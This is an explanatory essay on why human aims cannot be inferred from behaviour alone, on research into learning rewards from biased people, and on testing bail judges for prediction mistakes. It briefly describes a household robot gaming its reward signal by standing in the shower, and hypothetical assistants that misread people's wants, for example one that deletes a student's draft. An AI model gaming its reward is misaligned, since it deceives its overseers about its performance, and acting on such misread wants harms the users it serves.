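An assistant could try to hedge. Suppose it decides on each of 30 evenings whether to serve dessert. If she wants dessert, each evening with it is worth 1 to her and each evening without it is worth 0. If she wants to avoid dessert, these values are reversed. The assistant's regret is the best possible total minus the total it achieves.

| Evenings with dessert | Regret if she wants dessert | Regret if she wants to avoid it |
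|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 15 | 15 | 15 |

Whatever the assistant does, the two regrets add up to 30, so one of them is at least 15. That is half of 30, the regret of an assistant that does the wrong thing every time. The general result is

max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max Reg(π′, R)

Here π is the assistant's policy. The maximum on the left is over all reward functions, and the one on the right is over all reward functions and all policies π′ the assistant could have followed.

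The bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies robots whose reward signal may be false, such as a household robot that gets a high reading by standing in the shower. The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image, as in the dessert example. If nothing limits how the signal can be wrong, both functions fit everything the robot observes, and a policy that does well on one does badly on the other.

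A NeurIPS referee for Armstrong and Mindermann's paper objected that this part was not new. The bound is also less alarming than it sounds, because it describes the worst case for an observer that treats every reward function as possible. A sensible observer would consider some explanations more likely than others, and the usual way to do so without making assumptions specific to people is to prefer simple ones (Occam's razor). The referee regarded the proof that Occam's razor fails here as the paper's main contribution.

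### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When two explanations of what people want predict the same behaviour, the choice between them still matters, because an AI that acts on the wrong one will do the wrong things. A commenter on Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of an AI that concludes that people want heroin, since those who try it seek more, and that everyone else is making a mistake by not trying it. In physics, by contrast, choosing between theories that make identical predictions has no practical consequences. The post imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Occam's razor favours general relativity, but an engineer who believed in the angels would build the same satellites.

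Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Their argument has three steps.

1. Take the simplest compatible planner and reward function, whatever they are. One short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", produces the policy π.
2. A few more short instructions turn π into any of the degenerate explanations. For the greedy one, they are "give a reward of 1 to the action that π picks and 0 to all others" and "pick the action with the highest reward".
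3. Each degenerate explanation is therefore longer than the simplest one by at most the length of these instructions.

For example, if the shortest program for any compatible explanation has a million symbols and the instructions take 200, every degenerate explanation can be written in at most 1,000,200 symbols.

They also show that every explanation has a twin of almost the same length with the opposite reward function. To get the twin, the observer puts a minus sign in front of the reward function and another inside the planner, and the two cancel out. If the best account of the woman is that she likes dessert and is fairly good at getting what she likes, the twin is that she dislikes dessert and is fairly good at getting what she dislikes.

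Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If a program's running time counts as well as its length, the indifferent explanation is still among the simplest, and so are the other two if planners can read a reward function's source code. Requiring only a simple reward function does not help, because a reward of zero for everything is as simple as possible. Requiring only a simple planner favours the greedy explanation.

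### The programming language and the conjecture

These results depend on the programming language. In a language designed so that the single symbol "0" stands for the correct explanation of human behaviour, that explanation would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring the conversion instructions to be short, but do not say how short. Ordinary programming languages easily meet this requirement, since inserting a minus sign or searching for the highest number takes a line or two.

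Small differences in length can still matter. A common way to apply Occam's razor is to halve an explanation's initial probability for every extra bit in its program, so an explanation ten bits longer than its twin starts out about a thousand times less likely. The proof does not determine which twin is shorter, so the razor may favour the right one in some languages. But that would happen either by luck or because the designer built the answer into the choice of language.

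The paper's other main claim is a conjecture that the explanation people would accept, with sensible aims and recognisable biases, is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2004), in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they were willing to pay for goods, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Nearly everyone would say that the digits distorted the buyers' judgement and that the buyers did not truly value the goods more.

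To bid on a buyer's behalf, an AI would need much more than this verdict, including how far the digits had moved that buyer's offer and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that includes the bias has to contain such details for every situation and for hundreds of other biases. The greedy explanation needs none of these details because it treats nobody as having made a mistake, and buyers with high digits as wanting to pay more than buyers with low digits.

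The weak point in this argument is that an explanation can be very complicated and still be the shortest one available. If the brain produces behaviour by combining something like aims with something like a faulty planner, the shortest program for the person's policy might contain those same two parts. The degenerate explanations, which are built from the policy, would then be slightly longer than the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to aims and biases without finding one. They admit that this is not a proof, and it is fairly weak evidence, since none of those people had a complete record of what anyone would do in every situation. But even if the conjecture is false, the result about twins still holds, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer the true reward function to its opposite.

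### Why people agree about each other's mistakes

People routinely infer each other's aims and usually agree about them. When a friend dials a wrong number, nobody concludes that they wanted to talk to a stranger. This may seem puzzling if the theorem is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people share normative assumptions, for example about which aims are likely, that they did not learn from observation alone. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong suggests that these assumptions come from an "empathy machine" with which people model others as being like themselves. This works well because human minds are similar. An AI without this machinery could predict human behaviour perfectly and still conclude that people are fully rational, which Armstrong says would not be wrong.

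A commenter called Veedrac rejects this, saying that their preference for a happy life over one of agony is a fact about the world, whatever any observer assumes. Veedrac compares preferences with temperature. A scale can give higher numbers to hot things or to cold things, but that choice doesn't change which things are hotter. Armstrong replies that a generic outside observer would find no specific set of preferences in people, and that it is enough for people to have preferences by their own judgment.

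The theorem does not settle this dispute, and a designer does not have to. If Veedrac is right, the fact about what a person prefers lies in their experience, but a record of their behaviour still fits both that preference and its opposite. The designer therefore needs other information, just as someone who has only a column of temperature readings needs to be told which end of the scale is hot.

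People also do not always interpret behaviour the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Slovic and Tversky (1974) on the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate a standard rule of rational choice. The participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Miller (1984) found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. An AI that relied on human judgements about mistakes would therefore need a way to decide whose judgements to use. Asking people about their own choices does not avoid the problem, because their answers are also behaviour, and an observer has to assume they are honest and well informed.

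### Assuming that people are nearly rational

A more practical objection is that the modest assumption that people are at least roughly rational would rule out the absurd explanations. It would exclude the anti-greedy explanation, in which the woman does the opposite of what she wants every evening, and the indifferent planner, which would produce the same behaviour whatever she wanted.

But assuming near-rationality does not exclude the greedy explanation, in which she is perfectly rational. An observer who relied on that assumption alone would conclude that the buyers in the anchoring experiment wanted to pay according to their social security numbers. To avoid this conclusion, the observer must also assume something about rewards, for example that people do not care about those digits when they buy chocolate. Hardly anyone would dispute that, but it is a normative assumption that the buyers'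 offers do not establish.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) show that what an observer can infer about someone who is still learning a task depends on exactly what it assumes about them. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero, it can identify the learner's favourite action in each situation but, in general, nothing more. It might discover that the woman likes cake best, but not whether she would choose fruit over biscuits or how much she would give up for either. If the observer assumes Boltzmann-rational choice, it can also estimate the rewards, with a guaranteed limit on the error. They concede that this assumption does not fit human limitations, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need to know exactly how good each action is.

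Even knowing which bias a person has may not be enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study people who give a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t). In their example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. Before joining, the whole plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

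so the person joins. Once the person is at the gym, exercise is immediate and the benefits are one step away, so the rest of the plan is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

and the person goes home. Skalse and Abate prove that, for people who discount the future in this way, behaviour does not generally reveal enough about the reward function to determine the best policy for it. Their proof is for observers who already have the correct model of the bias.

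Observers do better when they know the aim and only have to find the mistakes. In a study described by Rawat and Rust, Anderson and colleagues (2025) assumed that professional tennis players serve to win the game, and used this to infer what the players believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) likewise recovers the attention biases of simulated decision-makers by taking their reward function as known. Go and chess were easy cases because their aim was also known. Other methods assume something about the form of human error and use that to infer the aim.

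*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that assuming human values take the form of a utility function, a single numerical score for outcomes, is already a normative commitment. This objection also applies to the reward functions in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. But accepting it would not help the observer, who would then have to consider people with conflicting or changing values in addition to all the explanations above.

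### Looking inside the head

The theorem concerns only what a person would do. Two explanations that predict the same actions might still correspond to different processes in the brain, which someone could in principle tell apart with a scanner.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a full house, three kings and two tens, which beats every hand Bob could have except four tens. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and the players compare hands. She may want the money and think Bob is unlikely to have four tens. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has four tens. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but each leads her to call when combined with the corresponding belief about Bob's hand.

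If Alice were a computer program, her code might settle the matter. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if the chance was above half. The other would estimate that chance from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below half. But this works only if the program's labels mean what they seem to mean. A brain has no labels, so the observer would first have to work out which activity represents the cards and which represents winning.

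Even full knowledge of how an agent works may not determine its aims. In the 2017 post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes a machine whose entire program is to keep pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then to keep pressing another. The machine might want to press the first button, in which case the switch works like forced brain surgery. It might always have wanted to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from an obligation. Or the switch might change which button it enjoys pressing. Armstrong opens the post by claiming that humans "have no values" unless one makes strong assumptions about their rationality.

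The machine is a poor model of a person because it has nothing resembling pleasure, regret or second thoughts. Evidence about such states could make some explanations of human behaviour far more natural than others, and a designer should not ignore it. But someone still has to decide which states count as wanting something and which as being misled. If the woman feels a craving before dessert and regret afterwards, a scan might detect both without showing which an assistant should act on.

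### Testing a person instead of watching

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether an observer could learn more by interfering. Their simulated user repeatedly chooses between options that succeed with different probabilities, and learns from the results. The observer sees the choices but not the results.

Suppose one café serves a good dessert 80% of the time and another 50% of the time, and a user fails to notice half of the good ones. The cafés then seem good to this user 40% and 25% of the time, so the user chooses exactly as an unbiased user would if those were the true rates. Biechy and colleagues prove that no amount of watching their choices can distinguish the two users. In their simulations, programs trained to spot the biased user from its choices did no better than guessing, at 50% accuracy. Seeing how good the desserts were would help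 an observer here, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies even to an observer who knows the environment perfectly.

Interfering helps detect confirmation bias, in which a user discounts results that contradict what they already believe. The observer repeatedly makes the user's favourite option fail. An unbiased user soon gives up on it, while a biased one discounts the failures and keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row distinguished the two types with few errors. A gentler version, in which the user always chose freely, took 27 rounds. The test doesn't work for the user in the café example, who recognises every bad dessert as bad and so reacts to failures as an unbiased user would.

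The researchers did not test people, and they acknowledge that 16 failures in a row would drive a real user away. The test also works only because the observer assumes that every user is either unbiased or biased in one particular way, and that both kinds of user want the option to succeed. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows how the person would react to any number of failures, yet it could just as well conclude that someone who keeps returning to a café with terrible desserts likes the café.

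## Inferring what people want from biased behaviour

Nobody can separate a person's aims from their mistakes using behaviour alone, so anyone inferring the aims has to assume something about the mistakes. Some researchers write a particular bias into their model of the person, and others try to learn the bias from examples. Researchers mostly test these methods on simulated people, whose aims they know because they programmed those aims themselves.

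### Why predicting people is not enough

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after making any sequence of observations. The observer has to produce any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano called this the easy version of the problem because real observers have far less data and computing power, and he considered even this version far from solved.

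A more accurate model of human behaviour only allows closer imitation, whereas in most of machine learning a more accurate model is a better one. If a chess player is going to blunder on move 30, a perfect predictor forecasts the blunder, and a system that plays the forecast moves makes it too. To do better by the player's own aims, the system also needs a model of which moves were mistakes. Christiano calls this model "the main affair" because it determines which human patterns the system keeps and which it drops.

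The models of human error available in 2015 were crude, and most added random noise to otherwise rational choices. Christiano thought such models were good enough for a narrow task such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He doubted that describing every way people depart from rationality would be easier than describing their whole behaviour. A principled theory of what the brain optimises might not help either, because the most likely answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean by their aims.

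### A walk past the doughnut shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled one familiar weakness, giving in to temptation. Their simulated person gives a reward that is d steps away a weight of

1 / (1 + k·d)

where k sets how steeply the weight falls. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting. With k = 1, it is the weighting that makes the person in Skalse and Abate's example join a gym and then go home without exercising.

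Suppose Alice can eat at a vegetarian café six steps from home or at one of two branches of a doughnut chain. One branch is on the way to the café, four steps from home. The other is three steps from home in a different direction. Alice sets off towards the café, reaches the doughnut shop on the way and goes in.

If she were rational and preferred doughnuts, she would have gone to the nearer branch, and if she preferred the café, she would have walked on. An observer who assumes she is rational can therefore explain her route only as a random mistake. If that observer looked only at where she ate, they would conclude that she likes doughnuts best.

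Discounting explains the route without any slip. Let a doughnut be worth 6 to Alice and the café 12, with k = 1.

| Where Alice is | Nearer doughnut shop | Doughnut shop on the way | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 6/4 = 1.50 | 6/5 = 1.20 | 12/7 = 1.71 |
| At the door of the shop on the way | – | 6/1 = 6.00 | 12/3 = 4.00 |

The café has the highest discounted value when Alice is at home, but the doughnut has the highest when she is at the door. An observer can reverse this calculation to infer her values from her choices. If a doughnut is worth 6 to her, she would have set off for the café only if it was worth more than 10.5, and she would have given in at the door only if the café was worth less than 18. She therefore values the café between 1.75 and 3 times as much as the doughnut she ate.

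These limits apply when Alice does not foresee the temptation. Evans and colleagues call such a person naive. A sophisticated person foresees the temptation and may take a longer route to avoid the shop.

Their program takes many combinations of preferences, discounting, false beliefs and random noise, and calculates how probable each is given the person's movements. In one test, the person ate doughnuts on two trips and took a detour to the café on a third. The program put the probability that the person preferred the café at 59%. A version without discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café trip as noise. Evans and colleagues also showed the three trips to 50 people, and 27 (54%) thought the person preferred the café. That is close to the program's figure, but also to an even split, so it is weak evidence that the program infers preferences the way people do.

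How people explain a trip depends on what they already know about the person. In another experiment, 120 participants first saw two trips that suggested the person liked the café, and they rated explanations based on temptation highest. Participants who had not seen those trips more often suggested a false belief or an ordinary preference, for example that the person did not know about the nearer doughnut shop or liked the further one better.

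The discount formula contains the normative assumption. It places the pull of a nearby doughnut in the planner, so the undiscounted value of each meal counts as what Alice wants. Someone who gave equal authority to the wishes of the moment would put the pull in her reward function, and then she would have made no mistake. The assumption is easy to accept for the daily smoker Evans and colleagues mention, who regrets smoking and wishes to quit. It is more doubtful for a person who enjoys an unplanned doughnut and never thinks about it again.

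### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

An observer who assumes the wrong bias can do harm. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An assistant that attributed the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

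The researchers therefore tried to learn the bias from data. Their simulated people moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Of the 12 kinds of simulated people, one planned perfectly, five had a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of these. A neural network served as the planner, taking a map and a reward function as input and producing a policy.

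In one method, researchers trained a network to predict behaviour from known rewards, using 7,000 examples. They then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the behaviour in 1,000 new examples. This assumes that someone already knows what people wanted in the training examples, and that people plan the same way in the new ones.

The alternative method assumed that people are close to optimal. The researchers first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 examples of behaviour for which the rewards were unknown.

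The table shows what share of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards. All four methods used the same type of network.

| Simulated people | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann-rational | Bias learned from known rewards | Bias learned by assuming near-optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 kinds | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Naive about temptation | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% |
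| Naive and noisy | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |
| Overconfident and noisy | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |

On average, learning the bias from known rewards scored 9.8 percentage points higher than assuming Boltzmann-rational choice, and learning it by assuming near-optimality scored 6.7 points higher. When the researchers skipped the initial training on a perfect planner, the average fell from 86.4% to 2.6%. One would expect this from the impossibility theorem, because without that training nothing favoured the true rewards over their opposites.

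Using the network lost more reward than learning the bias gained. For people who planned perfectly, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, researchers will have to combine learning from data with what they already know about human biases.

Their grids were also an easy test. The exact algorithm, which assumed rational planning, still scored over 96% for four of the five biased groups without noise. This is probably because these people usually reached the best square in the end, and an observer who knew that square knew nearly everything that mattered. Alice's case is harder because her bias changed where she ended up. Noise lowered the exact algorithm's score far more, to 8.7% for people who were noisy but otherwise unbiased.

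### Biases that reveal what people want

A bias can also make a person's aims easier to see. *Human irrationality* simulates a driver merging into traffic and an observer trying to work out which of four reward functions the driver has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four. But a driver who plans only three or five steps ahead will leave the road to overtake the car in front if speed matters enough.

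Telling four equally likely possibilities apart takes two yes-or-no answers. The behaviour of the driver who planned seven steps ahead supplied less than 1% of this information, while that of the driver who planned three steps ahead supplied half, enough to narrow the four possibilities to two.

Random slips can be informative too. A perfectly rational person who likes tea slightly more than coffee chooses tea every time, and so does one who likes it far more. Boltzmann-rational people choose tea more often the more they prefer it, so an observer who knows β can infer how strong the preference is from how often they choose tea.

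This depends on whether the observer has the right model of the bias. In the same simulations, observers who wrongly assumed Boltzmann-rational choice sometimes did worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their initial guess. For example, when a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon, such an observer takes this as evidence that the distant reward is not much larger.

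The observer's model did not have to be exact. Observers that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than those that assumed Boltzmann-rational choice. So did observers that attributed short-sightedness to steep discounting when the cause was a short planning horizon. But each simulated person had only one bias, while real people have many at once, including some that psychologists have not yet described.

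### How wrong the model can be

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that a tiny error in the model of a person can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Their theorem covers continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of observations, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose aims the observer gets badly wrong.

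Their example works like a heating dial that runs from 0 to 1. A number θ describes how warm a person likes the room, from 0 for cold to 1 for hot. The observer assumes that people choose settings noisily but tend towards the end of the dial they like. This is correct except that people with θ below 0.001 greatly overrate a tiny stretch of the dial next to 1. The stretch can be so narrow that they land on it only once in a thousand choices. If the observer sees only one choice by such a person and it falls in that stretch, the observer wrongly infers that the person loves the heat.

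This takes both a strange person and an unlucky observation, and Hong and colleagues consider the combination unlikely in practice. They also prove a reassuring result for better-behaved cases:

average of (θ̂ − θ)² ≤ (2/c) · D

Here θ is the true reward parameter and θ̂ is the inferred one. D is the average KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the assumed model, in the situations the person actually meets. The constant c reflects how sharply a choice distinguishes one value of θ from another. If c = 2 and D = 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.01, which corresponds to an error of about 0.1. Halving D halves the limit on the average squared error.

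The result holds if action probabilities, in both the real and the assumed behaviour, are strongly log-concave in θ. Roughly, this means that if raising θ makes an action less attractive, raising θ further must not make it attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better.

A sensible person's choices can violate this condition. Suppose one street has two restaurants, worth θ and 10 − θ, and another has one restaurant, worth 6. The first street is the better choice when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Hong and colleagues give a similar example on a small grid. A designer therefore cannot assume the condition holds, even for people who choose well.

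In their experiments, the inferred reward improved steadily as the model of the person did. One experiment used recordings of 10 people playing a moon-landing game, from which the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model of a near-perfect player and gradually blended in the real players' behaviour, and the error in the inferred position shrank without any sudden failures. This is encouraging, but each step moved the model directly towards the truth, which a designer who does not know the truth cannot arrange. Hong and colleagues also note that in some environments a small error in the reward causes a large loss.

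### Ordinary mistakes about people

More ordinary errors can also mislead an observer. Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider someone who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. A rational person would do the task on the first day or never, because waiting only makes the result slightly less valuable. After six days of delay, an observer who assumes rational choice with some noise is very confident that finishing the task is worth less to the person than the effort. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident of this. When the person finally does the work, the observer who assumed rationality attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns to roughly the initial estimate.

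An observer's mistakes about what a person knows have similar effects. If the observer assumes that someone knew a café's opening hours, walking there after it has closed makes that person appear to like walking. Someone who keeps forgetting passwords appears to want to reset them. Observers may also misjudge what counts as a choice. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, it is unclear whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values, but software that labels it as an action treats it as evidence of them.

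Testing models by how well they predict behaviour may fail to expose such mistakes. Suppose a person does a boring task for 99 days in order to reach an important goal on day 100. The theory that the person enjoys boring tasks correctly predicts 99 of the 100 days. A theory with the right goal could predict all 100, but a few small errors about how the person plans would bring it below 99. An observer who chose the more accurate theory would then be wrong about what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans accept that more detailed observation could help, since how a person does the task may reveal its purpose. But they say that simple models, such as early language models that ignored grammar, have sometimes predicted better than models that seemed closer to the underlying mechanism.

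### Recent methods for unknown biases

A newer method avoids most of the loss on Shah and colleagues' benchmark by inferring rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on examples in which both the behaviour and the rewards are known. It did at least as well as the older method based on known rewards for all 12 kinds of simulated people, and its scores were close to the maximum.

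The method can also infer rewards from behaviour that does not accomplish the task. In one simulation, a robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but the demonstrators only reached towards the goal without picking up the object. Robots trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for robots trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the demonstrations or assumed they were near-optimal made no progress. In a simpler task, the network also worked with demonstrators that always reached for the wrong place, provided the error was consistent enough for the network to reverse it.

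This takes a lot of labelled data. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations for which the researchers supplied the reward. On a version of the pick-up task with especially misleading demonstrations, the robots closed 78% of the distance with this much data, but only 2% with 80 tasks and 100 labelled situations each. The people or robots the network later observes must also make the same kinds of mistakes as the demonstrators in the training data. Schwarzer and colleagues used programmed demonstrators throughout, so their results do not show how well the method would work with human biases.

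Other recent work still assumes a form of error but chooses it more carefully. A person who avoids a small risk of collision may care a lot about collisions, or may give small probabilities too much weight. An observer who assumes that people weigh outcomes by their true probabilities will attribute all the caution to the person's values. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) instead uses cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model of how people distort probabilities and weigh losses against gains. For risk-sensitive decision-makers, this method produced rewards that led to better choices. The researchers have yet to validate it with human participants.

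A learner can also limit the damage from a bias without identifying it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers people who act as if they were pursuing a slightly wrong reward. With enough data, acting on the reward inferred from their behaviour works about as well in new environments as the people themselves would. This is useful for a robot taking over a task, but it falls short of what Christiano wanted because the robot inherits the mistake.

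Waiting for people to correct themselves may not work either. Biechy and colleagues simulated users with confirmation bias, some of whom settled permanently on a worse option. Over 1,000 choices, the biased users lost 17 times as much reward as unbiased ones. The researchers leave open whether an observer could detect this bias from the users' choices alone.

Another approach is to draw weaker conclusions from each piece of behaviour. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot's movements. The method treats a correction as a sign that the person preferred the new path to the robot's plan, without assuming that the new path was ideal. It also uses the time when the person stepped in, assuming that the robot's behaviour had been getting worse until then. The learned values helped to infer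 the person's goal and predict corrections, including for people who were not in the training data. But nobody can observe a person's values directly, so Wang and Fitzgerald had to judge the method by these predictions. Good predictions do not establish which of a person's habits are mistakes.

A related problem for methods that learn a bias from known rewards is finding out what the rewards are. *Human irrationality* points out that if researchers ask volunteers what they want, biases may distort the answers too. Researchers can instead assign an aim, such as landing on a pad in a game, and assume that the volunteers adopt it. However, Shah and colleagues think that people probably have different biases in different tasks, so the mistakes someone makes in the game may be little help in predicting the ones they make when choosing lunch.

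## Bail decisions: did the judges mispredict, or did they want something else?

After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Under the city's system, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court. A program can learn to predict that risk from what earlier defendants did, without imitating any judge. If the program then ranks defendants differently from a judge, the judge may have misjudged the risk, but may also have known something missing from the records or cared about something besides whether defendants appeared.

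### A program trained on what defendants did

For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues built a program that uses the recorded facts of a case, such as the charge and the defendant's criminal record, to estimate the probability that the defendant will miss court. A program trained to reproduce the judges' decisions would also have learned their mistakes.

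The judges still influenced the data by choosing whom to release, because nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. The missing outcomes are probably not a random sample. A judge may have jailed people for seeming hostile or confused at the hearing, which the records do not mention. A program that learned only from released defendants could wrongly treat those jailed people as safe.

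Differences between judges help with this problem. Judges work shifts on a rotating calendar, so defendants are assigned to them largely by chance, and lenient and strict judges see similar people. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 80. The strict judge releases 70, and 10 of those 70 miss court. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 80 and simulate jailing the ten defendants the program rates riskiest. They know how the other 70 behaved because the lenient judge released them. If only six of those 70 missed court, using the program would have jailed as many people as the strict judge did, with four fewer missed court dates.

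Kleinberg and colleagues estimated from simulations that the program could reduce missed court dates, which their figures call "crime", by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. They concluded that judges at every level of leniency misuse the information in defendants' records.

### Aims the program leaves out

A judge might release a woman who is likely to miss court because she is the only person looking after her children. The same judge might jail a man who would certainly turn up, because he is accused of beating his wife and she is still at home. Another judge might insist on treating two people alike because they were arrested for the same act. A program that learns only from missed court dates ignores these reasons, so a researcher who used it as the standard would wrongly count such decisions as prediction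 mistakes.

Kleinberg and colleagues called this problem omitted payoff bias, and they checked some of the judges' most likely aims. In the simulations, the program reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and it could achieve its gains while also reducing racial disparities in jailing. A judge concerned about violence or racial equality would therefore have little reason to prefer the actual decisions to the program's. But checking an aim this way requires data on it, and there are always more aims to check.

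The comparison also pooled many judges. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) set out the conditions under which researchers can identify prediction mistakes. In the 2022 version, Rambachan points out that the pooled comparison relies on three assumptions: all judges have the same aims, those aims do not depend on who the defendant is, and no judge has better private information than another. None of these is very plausible. Strict and lenient judges presumably differ in how much they mind sending someone to jail, and some may be better at reading people.

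Dropping all three assumptions without replacing them would leave nothing to test. If a judge may care about every recorded characteristic, almost any pattern of decisions fits some set of aims, much as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

### Choices that no permitted aim can explain

Rambachan replaces the three assumptions with a weaker one. The researcher divides the recorded characteristics into two groups. Those in the first group, such as race or age, may affect both the risk and how the judge feels about jailing the person, while those in the second, such as a history of missed court dates, may affect only the risk. Economists call this an exclusion restriction because it excludes the second group from the judge's aims.

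The judge can make two kinds of error. Let a be the cost, in the judge's own eyes, of releasing someone who then misses court, and b the cost of jailing someone who would have appeared. If the judge thinks the probability of a missed court date is p, the expected cost of release is p·a and the expected cost of jail is (1 − p)·b. The judge should release the defendant if

p < b / (a + b)

A judge who considers a missed court date three times as bad as an unnecessary jailing should release people whose risk of missing court is below 25%. If the judge considers the two errors equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The researcher does not need to know the threshold, which can differ between judges and vary in any way with the characteristics in the first group.

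Among defendants who are alike in the first group of characteristics, however, a judge has only one threshold. Everyone the judge releases should have a risk at or below it, and everyone the judge jails should have a risk at or above it. If the judge's beliefs are right on average, the same holds for the actual rates in any subgroup:

highest rate among released subgroups ≤ threshold ≤ lowest rate among jailed subgroups

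This rule still holds when the judge has information that no one else has. A judge who correctly notices at the hearing that a defendant is about to flee will jail that person, which lowers the rate among the released and raises it among the jailed. Rambachan also proves the converse, that if the inequality between the two rates holds, some threshold and some private information would make all of the judge's choices optimal. In that case, these data cannot show that the judge made a mistake.

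### One judge and two hundred defendants

Suppose a judge sees 200 defendants of the same race and similar age. Half have missed several court dates and half have missed none. The researcher assumes that this history affects the risk but not the judge's aims.

| | Several missed dates | No missed dates |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Released | 60 | 80 |
| Released, then missed court | 27 (45%) | 6 (7.5%) |
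| Jailed | 40 | 20 |

Of the people with a bad history whom the judge released, 45% missed court, so the judge's threshold must be at least 45%. It also can't be higher than the rate at which the 20 jailed people with a clean history would have missed court if released. Nobody knows that rate, but more lenient judges provide an upper limit on it.

Suppose lenient judges release 95 of every 100 defendants with a clean history, and seven of the 95 miss court. Even if the other five would all have missed court too, the total would be at most 12 in 100. Six of the 80 defendants the first judge released missed court, so at most six of the 20 in jail, or 30%, would have done so.

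The judge's threshold would therefore have to be at least 45% and at most 30%. No values of a and b satisfy both conditions, and nothing the judge might have noticed in the courtroom could reconcile them. The judge could have expected fewer missed court dates, with the same number of people in jail, by releasing some of the 20 and jailing an equal number of the 60.

The argument needs both assumptions. Without the lenient judges, the 20 people in jail might all have been certain to flee, and the judge might have recognized this in each case. Without the exclusion restriction, the judge could have two thresholds, for example 50% for people with a bad history and 20% for the rest. That would be a strange policy, but a judge might adopt it if they thought that people with chaotic lives miss court through no fault of their own and come out of jail worse than they went in.

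### The 25 busiest judges

Rambachan applied the test to arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. The main sample has 569,256 cases and 265 judges, who released 72% of the defendants. Rambachan tested the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom heard at least 5,000.

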